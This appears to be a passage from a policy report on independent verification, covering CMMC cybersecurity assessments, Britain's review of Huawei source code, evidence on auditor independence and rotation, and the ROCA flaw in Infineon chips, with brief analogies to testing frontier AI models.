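*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports conference remarks by Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. She said that more than 1,100 organisations and individuals had responded to the department's consultation, and that over half supported the pause. She also criticised the assessments for checking security at a single moment. Later reporting cast some doubt on the case for the pause. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems of a Federal News Network investigation, describes internal digests of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, special computer systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees, but much of the cost came from security measures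 that contracts had already required for years. Suspending the assessments saves the cost of those measures only for companies that were not complying.

The Cyber AB argued that self-assessment had already failed, a conclusion it has an interest in. But it also admitted, against its own interest, that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the government's later check, because staff were reluctant to report their own shortcomings to their managers.

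Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of the suspended phase among the options. By 30 October the department had not approved any of them or set a new date. The assessor firms have paid for secure networks and trained staff, and the Cyber AB warned that they could not survive another long interruption. Anyone who asks private firms to invest in becoming verifiers has to persuade them that the demand will last.

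### Clearing a person and accrediting a firm

A security clearance shows that someone was judged unlikely to betray a secret, but not that they can audit a contract. Similarly, a laboratory's accreditation does not show that none of its staff would sell a client's source code. GAO demonstrated the difference between trustworthiness and competence in 2009, when it reviewed 69 DCAA audits and related assignments. It found serious deficiencies in 65 of them, including too little testing and threats to the auditors' independence, even though the auditors were government employees with no fee to lose.

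CMMC is unusual in testing both trustworthiness, through background checks, and competence, through examinations and ISO/IEC 17020. Governments have combined the two elsewhere, for instance by requiring security clearances for the technical staff of Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain. Doing both is slow because clearances take months. A 2004 US law set a target average of 60 days for the fastest 90% of clearance decisions, but in late 2024 the equivalent averages were roughly 140 days for a Secret clearance and 250 for Top Secret. The backlog of investigations reached about 725,000 in 2018 before the government cut it.

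Agencies generally accept one another's clearances, so an experienced auditor does not have to repeat the process. But if regulators required Top Secret clearances for people who test AI models, a new testing firm would have to find a sponsor and then wait most of a year for its staff to be cleared. A developer might release several models in that time. Many good AI researchers are not US citizens and could not qualify. A background check without a formal clearance, as in CMMC, could admit more of them if the regulator accepted equivalent checks from other countries.

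## Ten years of public reports on the review of Huawei's source code

In November 2010, Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The company had become a major supplier to British phone and internet companies after winning a contract to upgrade BT's network in 2004. Officials wanted to know whether its equipment had weaknesses, accidental or deliberate, that someone could use to intercept traffic or shut down a network. To find out, they needed a verifier to read Huawei's source code, which the company kept secret. The centre's staff needed both a security clearance and the skill to find flaws in software.

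Most verifiers of trade secrets leave little public record of their work. The verifier of Huawei's source code had an oversight board that published seven annual reports from 2015 to 2021, and the board repeatedly said it had seen no need for a confidential annex.

### Employed by Huawei, cleared by the state

Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). But the staff's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later took over this role. The NCSC described the centre as belonging to Huawei but under NCSC direction.

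Staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services hold. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and had to leave. The requirement also slowed hiring. From April to December 2015, 359 people applied and nine accepted jobs, one of whom then withdrew, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Sixty-seven of the candidates whom recruitment agencies put forward did not meet the basic conditions for clearance.

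In 2018 the centre moved to a building that had to protect both British secrets and Huawei's. British security teams checked that it was secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

The centre, the NCSC and the telecoms operators set the year's priorities together, and a senior NCSC official approved the final programme. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The programme was commercially sensitive, because a list of the products an operator wanted tested would reveal what it planned to install. The oversight board therefore did not normally see the details.

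The government created the board in 2014. The year before, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had heavily criticised the centre, as the Taipei Times (2016) recalled, and asked for GCHQ to have a stronger role in overseeing it. The head of GCHQ's cyber security work chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Civil servants, other Huawei managers and two telecoms operators also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision.

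Each year the board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors had the same clearance as the centre's staff. They looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, the work programme and the release of reports. The chair and deputy chair had to agree on the auditor, so Huawei had a say in the choice. Ernst & Young carried out all seven audits. GCHQ had proposed keeping the firm for the second one because arranging clearances and confidentiality agreements was complicated, which suggests that secrecy rules can discourage changing auditors.

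At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff. Despite the pandemic, they produced 30 reports that year: 24 on individual products, five on products as a particular operator had installed them, and one on software quality. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists four observations from that year's audit:

- Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing.
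- Three staff did not yet have clearance, one of them after 12 months.
- The centre had missed several monthly progress meetings.
- Huawei delivered hardware late for six of the centre's nine requests.

The board concluded that none of these had harmed the centre's independence. Auditors had found late deliveries in earlier years too, one of which delayed a review in 2019. A company could deliberately hinder its verifier by delivering late, without refusing a request.

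### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The board's conclusions became much less favourable between 2016 and 2018:

| Report | Conclusion on the risks to national security | Assessment of Huawei's engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | Efforts to improve it were starting to show benefits |
| 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Better than before, but below industry good practice |
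| 2018 | Only limited assurance | Repeated discovery of critical shortfalls |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance | Serious and systematic defects, with no material progress |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance | The same defects, with limited progress |
| 2021 | The centre remains essential to managing the risks | No overall improvement during 2020 |

The 2017 report raised two problems that led to the change. Huawei had been sending the centre only part of its source code, and it could not reliably produce the same program twice from the same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) added a third problem. Important software from an outside supplier would lose its normal support in 2020, often long before the products containing it were due to go out of service.

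Accountants use "limited assurance" for a defined level of confidence below reasonable assurance. The HCSEC Oversight Board seems to have used the phrase more loosely. In its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the board explained that the phrase meant Huawei's way of developing and supporting software made the risks hard to manage over the long term. It added that the phrase was not a judgment on the security of British networks at the time.

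In 2018 the reviewers compared two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station. The earlier one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the later one, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The reviewers also counted calls to functions that copy data within memory. Some of these functions are unsafe because they do not check whether the data will fit, and Huawei had rules against using them. About 11% of the direct calls still went to unsafe functions. In some places programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a search of the source code for the forbidden names would have missed it. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The reviewers could count the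 unsafe calls because they had examined the finished program as well as the source code.

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference.

### Binary equivalence

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. A reviewer who finds no flaws in the source code has learned little about a router in an operator's network unless the router's binary came from that code. The vendor might have sent an old version or left out some files. A dishonest vendor could remove a secret way in from the reviewers' copy and leave it in the product.

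Reviewers can rule this out by establishing binary equivalence:

1. The vendor supplies all the source code for one version of a product, together with the compiler, settings and other tools it used to build the binary.
2. The reviewers build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one that the vendor released to customers. The two need not be identical, since even a recorded date can differ, but the reviewers must be able to explain the differences.
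4. They check that the equipment in the network is running the released binary.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been extracting only some of the code for the reviewers. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all of it, along with the tools, and it finished resending the code for earlier products in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

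Huawei and the centre then tried four products from different parts of the company. By mid-2018 they could repeatedly build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions the operators did not have. The reviewers traced the trouble to Huawei's build process. The build computers still held leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. By early 2019 the centre and the NCSC thought Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to continue product by product.

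The reviewers had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this "a bespoke project", because Huawei had made a special effort for these products and its normal process still did not give repeatable results. Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

A successful match shows only that the reviewers have the right code, which may still be full of flaws. Each match also covers only one version. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the reviewers had to analyse each one separately.

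A tester of AI models likewise has to show that the model under test is the one the public uses. Part of this is easier with model weights, because the tester can check that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes, without rebuilding anything. But a telecoms operator has the router in its own building and can copy the binary from it, whereas users of most frontier models only receive answers from computers that the developer controls. A developer could show the tester one set of weights and run another. One possible remedy is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.

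The developer may also change the filters and instructions around the model without touching the weights, or serve several variants at once, much as Huawei did with its base stations. A tester who wants to confirm how a developer trained a model cannot normally do what Huawei's reviewers did and rebuild it, because training a frontier model costs too much to repeat and would probably not produce exactly the same weights.

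### Severe findings from people on Huawei's payroll

The centre broke rules that most of the regimes described so far treat as basic. Its staff worked for Huawei, the company they were checking. One of their official objectives was to help Huawei's developers improve. The EU's carbon rules would probably bar a verifier from giving a client such help. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been setting the reviewers' bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. When the centre needed a new director in 2015, Huawei drafted the job description, and the choice needed its approval.

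The reviewers nevertheless produced findings that damaged their employer, and Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to each year's text. Huawei funded the centre but had few ways to use that funding to influence it. The state decided who could get clearance and therefore who could keep a job there. GCHQ chaired the panel that interviewed candidates for director, and the centre had its own career structure, which rewarded technical skill. Staff could also find other work easily because British security companies wanted people with their experience. Huawei had good reason to keep funding the centre because the government tied the company's place in British networks to the centre's work.

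It also mattered that the centre controlled when Huawei saw its findings, which few commercial verifiers could do with a client. From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei could not ask for changes first. The 2019 audit found three cases in which Huawei had received a report early, all about low-impact issues, and the centre changed its software to prevent this. That year the centre also delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that British operators could protect themselves first.

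These safeguards made the centre depend less on Huawei and more on the state. The NCSC directed the centre's work and assessed its competence, and the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board that reported on both. Ernst & Young's audit did not cover the quality of the technical work, so no published review of that quality came from anyone independent of both Huawei and the NCSC. This mattered in 2015 and 2016, when the board declared the risks sufficiently mitigated even though the reviewers could not yet prove that they were reading the right code and Huawei was sending them only part of it.

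The board's conclusions mention no leak of Huawei's source code. However, the audit did not cover physical or computer access at the centre, so outsiders cannot tell how well the centre protected the code.

### Finding defects without the power to fix them

Huawei was better at repairing individual flaws than at changing the practices that caused them. In 2010 British officials first demanded that Huawei properly control its software versions and build tools. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on many of the remaining problems, but Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the board concluded that the problems were real and affected products across the company.

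In September 2018 the board asked for a plan to fix just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei submitted a document that mostly described its existing procedures. The company got four more weeks but made no substantive progress. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software development, but by the end of 2019 the NCSC had not seen a credible plan for the money.

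The NCSC could direct specific repairs in an emergency, as it did in 2019 after the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment. It told Huawei to patch the flaws, rewrite the code responsible and redesign the product's security. Huawei patched the flaws on time but added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences, and it did not finish the rewrite that year. By the end of 2020 it had fixed all the flaws and rewritten some of the code.

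Power over what operators bought might have been a stronger incentive, but the board had none. In 2020 "a contractual matter" also limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre analysed. The HCSEC Oversight Board linked this to uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill, gave no details of the contract, and insisted that neither contracts nor negotiations should restrict the NCSC's choice. A regulator could avoid this problem by putting the right to choose into law, so that it does not depend on an agreement with the audited firm.

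### Sanctions and the end of the board

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The listing soon covered Huawei's British subsidiary, and therefore the centre, which then had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools and equipment. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new subsidiary that was not on the list, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited.

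The United States tightened its rules in May 2020, and in July the British government decided that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that it and the centre could no longer vouch for them. Huawei was replacing American components with others, and the reviewers would have had to do much more work on hardware to be as confident as before. The oversight board had no part in these decisions. The government had not excluded Huawei after years of reports about bad engineering, but it now did so partly because the centre might be unable to check future equipment properly.

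The telecoms security bill became law in November 2021, and in October 2022 the government used it to make the 2027 deadline legally binding. The board appears to have published no annual report after 2021. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in 2023, has since confirmed that the board's work is over. It said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Huawei equipment remains in British networks, but the public no longer gets a yearly account of what reviewers find in it. It is also unclear how much reviewing the centre still does.

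## Experiments and statistics on who chooses, pays and rotates the verifier

Huawei's reviewers criticised the company that paid them, but they had the British state's backing. Most commercial verifiers have no such backing, and a client who dislikes their findings can hire someone else next year. One large field experiment and several statistical studies have measured how much this dependence on clients affects what verifiers report.

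### When honesty pays

Suppose a verifier finds a serious problem at a client's factory. If it leaves the problem out of its report, someone may find out and punish it. If it reports the problem, the client may leave. A verifier that cares only about money will report honestly when

p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that someone catches a false report, and L is what the verifier then loses. q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the future profit the verifier expects from that client.

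The following numbers are invented. The verifier makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten more years, so V, the value of keeping the client, is $100,000 (ignoring interest). An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, which costs the verifier $40,000 on average. A false report has a 2% chance of being caught, and losing its accreditation would cost the verifier $500,000, so a false report costs it $10,000 on average, $30,000 less than an honest one.

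| Reform | Term it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the verifier | q falls to zero | Honesty costs nothing |
| A second team repeats some checks | p rises, say to 10% | A false report costs $50,000, so honesty pays |
| Heavier penalties | L rises | Honesty pays only if L exceeds $2 million |
| The firm must leave after a fixed term | V shrinks as the end approaches | Honesty pays once two years of fees or fewer remain |
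| A bonus for accuracy | L rises, because a false report forfeits the bonus | Depends on the bonus and on p |

Few small testing firms are worth $2 million, so heavier penalties alone would probably fail here. Rotating whole firms, as California does, helps only near the end of a firm's permitted time with a client, and the EU's rotation of lead auditors changes none of the terms for the firm. If other companies hear that a verifier is strict, V should include their business too, so limiting how long a verifier keeps each client would help even less.

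In the model, the verifier knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Verifiers also miss problems because they lack training or have stopped looking, and none of the four terms accounts for that.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

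Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

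The sample was all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factory had to accept its auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
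- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

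Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
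| Backcheck readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors had apparently been writing down readings that were within the limit but not implausibly low. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some clustering just under the limit remained.

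Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the reformed system. This suggests that the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors. In the strictest version of this comparison, which also subtracts the backcheck reading, the estimate is smaller and not statistically significant.

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group than among those in the old system, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times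 the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the estimated difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

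### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the flat fee, the backchecks and the bonuses. Testing each part alone would have needed many more factories. It might also have been pointless, because the parts support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a central pool would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Without backchecks, an auditor could skip the measurements, take a bribe and still keep the higher fee.

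Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, just as the bonuses began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at factories in the old system, presumably because they realised those audits might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, which in the model's terms means that raising L achieves little while p is close to zero.

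Three features of the Gujarat experiment limit how well its result applies elsewhere. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, whereas two competent people can read the same source code and disagree about whether it is safe. The regulator also punished factories often, and in the year before the study it had water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of them. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding.

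### Who pays

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied auditors hired by Western brands to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using records from 2004 to 2009 provided by one of the largest auditing companies. They compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, and adjusted for the number of auditors, earlier audits and conditions in the country.

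The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, a difference of about half a violation per audit. The effect is far smaller than in Gujarat, but here the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the factory could seldom shop for a lenient auditor even when it paid. This suggests that choosing the auditor matters more than paying, although no study has randomized the two separately.

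Research on credit ratings has found a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Short and colleagues cite other studies in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. The finding on competition matters to regulators who plan to accredit many verifiers so that none becomes indispensable, because as long as clients choose their verifier, each new one gives them another chance to find leniency.

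### Returning to the same site

Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member of the team had audited the factory before. The researchers adjusted for the fact that factories tend to improve between audits (the second audit found nearly one violation fewer than the first). A returning auditor may look mainly where the problems were last time, or may have become friendly with the managers.

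A lower count of violations can mean a better factory or a worse audit. Ball, Siemsen and Shah avoided this ambiguity in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) by counting product recalls instead. They linked 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device factories over seven years to 2,863 recalls, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (INFORMS, 2017). Ball argued that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate (Cutting Tool Engineering, *UI study*).

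The results of an investigator's first visit to a factory predicted later recalls well, but the results of the same investigator's later visits were unreliable. Compared with a first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. The researchers estimated that never sending the same investigator back to a factory would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel.

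These numbers are uncertain. The 57% is based on only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits and 3,197 first visits, according to the study's online appendix. The FDA also did not assign its investigators at random. If it tends to send investigators back to factories it is already concerned about, some of the extra recalls reflect those concerns. The figure of 100 recalls is a projection from the statistical model, and nobody has tried the policy.

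Still, q is zero for FDA investigators, so the model predicts that they will always report honestly. If familiarity makes their inspections less thorough anyway, ending payment by the client solves only part of the problem.

Government inspectors also differ widely in how often they find problems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) looked at FDA drug inspectors who had made at least ten visits to India or to China since 2014. Sixteen found problems in all of their more than 325 inspections in India, while two others found none in 24. One inspector found nothing wrong in 20 of 23 Chinese inspections but reported problems in almost half of those in the United States. The committee wondered about bribery. Its letter does not rule out that inspectors visited different kinds of factory, but a gap this wide probably also reflects differences between the inspectors.

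### What rotation costs

Replacing a verifier also means losing what that verifier has learned. Financial audit has the longest record of this, because a large company's accounts take years to understand. When Congress reformed the profession in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not require it.

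Italy has long required listed companies to rotate their audit firms. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years under a new audit firm than in later years. Audits also became more expensive overall.

China requires companies to change the partner who leads their audit but lets them keep the same audit firm. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) counted how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The last-year effect is roughly what the model predicts, though partners may also want to fix problems before a colleague reads their files.

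The evidence on rotation therefore seems to conflict. Factory and device inspections seem to get worse when the same person returns, while Italian company audits seem to get better with time. In Gujarat, false reports were widespread despite a three-year limit on audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings, where an auditor must first learn a client's books.

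Part of the conflict goes away if we separate experience of the job from experience of the site. Short and colleagues found that auditors with more years at the auditing company reported more violations, although each extra year added less. A team also reported about one more violation when its best-trained member had taken seven more courses. The best inspector may therefore be an experienced auditor who has not inspected that site before. Such auditors are easy to find for clothing factories, which are much alike, but harder to find for a product that only a few people understand. A frontier AI model is probably closer to a bank's accounts than to a clothing factory in this respect.

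Ball, Siemsen and Shah used their statistical model to test a cheaper policy, under which the same investigator may return to a site but never twice in a row. This policy also removed the extra risk of recalls. Two investigators who alternate would each keep some knowledge of the site, and each would expect the other to inspect it next.

### Inspecting the auditors

The 2002 reform also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In the model, the reform raised p and L but left q and V unchanged.

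Some foreign governments refused to admit the PCAOB's inspectors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that admitted the inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors in countries that admitted them gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

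Together with the clue from the backchecks in Gujarat, this suggests that supervision can improve a system in which clients still choose their auditors. That matters because the alternative is rare. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The US armed services come close to being an exception, because the Pentagon's inspector general hires the firms that audit them.

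### Visits without warning

A surprise visit changes what the verifier can see, regardless of who pays the verifier. Drug inspection should be a good place to study this, because American factories generally get no warning while foreign ones may get up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO testimony reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The direct evidence is thin. The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India in 2014 and 2015. The trade press article *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* says the inspections exposed significant problems, but the FDA ended the trial, and a House committee was still asking why in 2024. A second trial began in India in March 2022. The online update to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) says the FDA evaluated the first phase in April 2023 but does not give the results. Pharma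 Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* says the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025.

The FDA has since announced that it will expand unannounced inspections abroad. It argued that it had found serious deficiencies at foreign factories more than twice as often as at American ones, even though it warned the foreign ones in advance, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Foreign factories may have more problems, or the FDA may pick worse ones to visit, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of warning them. The FDA made more surprise drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, so better data may follow.

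Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether unannounced inspections find more problems. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, a study of Finnish food inspections, found that 16.2% of unannounced visits ended in a grade of C, against 6.5% of announced ones. Some of the largest differences were in things that staff can fix in an afternoon, such as dirty work clothes and untidy storerooms. In dairies, though, top grades were slightly more common on unannounced visits. Short and colleagues found only 0.2 more violations per unannounced audit, a difference that could easily be chance. Notice probably matters most for problems that a company can hide quickly, for example by rewriting a logbook, and less for those that take more than a week to fix, such as a poor ventilation system.

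### The case against carbon-offset auditors

A company that buys a carbon offset credit pays for a project elsewhere, such as protecting a forest, and counts the reduction in emissions as its own. The developer of each project chooses and pays the auditor who approves it. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, *Science*, 2025) argues that this auditing does not work and that more of it will not help. Researchers have found greatly exaggerated benefits in most of the projects they have examined closely, and more than 80% of credits issued might not reflect real reductions.

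The article drew on a longer study of 95 projects that had passed an audit and were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had approved at least one of these projects. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) quotes Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, calling this "evidence of a structural problem with the auditing program". Verra could hardly solve the problem by expelling the firms responsible, as it could if there were only a few, because it would lose nearly two-thirds of its auditors.

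Giles and Coglianese blame auditors' failures on an unconscious bias towards findings that suit the client, as well as on fear of losing the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). Drilled, a climate news outlet, quotes the longer study's point that sellers, buyers and registries all gain when a project claims more credits. The buyer of an inflated offset gets what it wanted at a lower price, whereas a factory's pollution has victims, and a regulator may act for them.

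The 64% figure does not show how often auditors err. The researchers chose the 95 projects because earlier work had found them to be exaggerated, so the study has no sound projects for comparison. If, to use invented numbers, every auditor wrongly approved just 2% of projects and had handled 50, the chance that a given auditor had made at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nobody has examined most projects closely, though, so the true share of auditors with a bad approval could well be higher.

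An honest auditor could also have approved many of these projects. The benefit of protecting a forest depends on how many trees would have been lost otherwise. Nobody can observe that number, so the developer estimates it, and the auditor checks whether the estimate follows the registry's rules. If the rules allow a generous estimate, changing who pays the auditor will not correct it. The offset industry disputed the article, and its authors' rejoinder appears in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*.

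Gujarat's reform is a reason to doubt the most pessimistic reading of Giles and Coglianese. Auditors there were at least as compromised, yet most of the false reporting stopped within two years. But under the reform clients no longer chose their auditors, and it relied on a quantity that a second team could measure and a regulator that wanted the truth. The voluntary offset market has no such regulator and often lacks a quantity that a second team could measure.

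### What these studies leave out

These studies measure whether verifiers find and report problems, but not whether they leak what they see. The secrets in a textile mill's waste water were also probably not worth much. A regulator who copied the most successful reforms would therefore have good evidence about whether verifiers report honestly, but almost none about the risk to trade secrets.

The reforms differ in how many more people they expose a secret to. Paying the verifier from a central pool adds nobody. Random assignment also adds nobody, but the company can no longer refuse a verifier it distrusts, so the regulator would first have to screen out verifiers with ties to competitors. Backchecks bring in a second team, and rotation adds another person or firm every few years. Surprise visits give a company no time to put away secrets unrelated to the inspection.

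Alternating between two cleared verifiers looks attractive in this respect because only one more person learns the secret. That person could also do the backchecks.

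## Case reports of missed defects and leaked secrets

Statistical studies can show that verifiers overlook problems, but not how a competent verifier missed a particular one. Detailed reports on a few well-known failures, including some leaks, help explain that. Case reports cannot show how often verifiers fail, because a failure is reported only if someone discovers it and makes it public. Nobody knows how many certified products have undiscovered flaws.

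### Weak keys from a certified chip

The German company Infineon makes security chips for passports, identity cards and laptops. Its chips can create keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. To create a key, the chip picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them. The product, N, is part of the public key and is safe to share because working out p and q from it would normally take far too long.

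Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, showed in 2017 that Infineon's software had been choosing from far too few primes. The flaw became known as ROCA. To save time on a small processor, the software built each prime from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is fixed for each key length. It is the product of the first 39 primes for the shortest keys and of more primes for longer ones. The chip chose only k and a at random. The last term is the remainder after dividing 65537ᵃ by M.

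If M were 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), for example, a large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. The product of two powers of 65537 is also a power of 65537, so N leaves one of those 12 remainders too, and anyone can check this without knowing p or q. A quarter of ordinary keys would pass that check by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴, so a key that passes almost certainly came from this software.

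The pattern also let the researchers recover the primes. They guessed the remainder, which gave them roughly half the digits of p, and calculated the rest with a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith had published in 1996. They reduced the guesses to a manageable number by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it.

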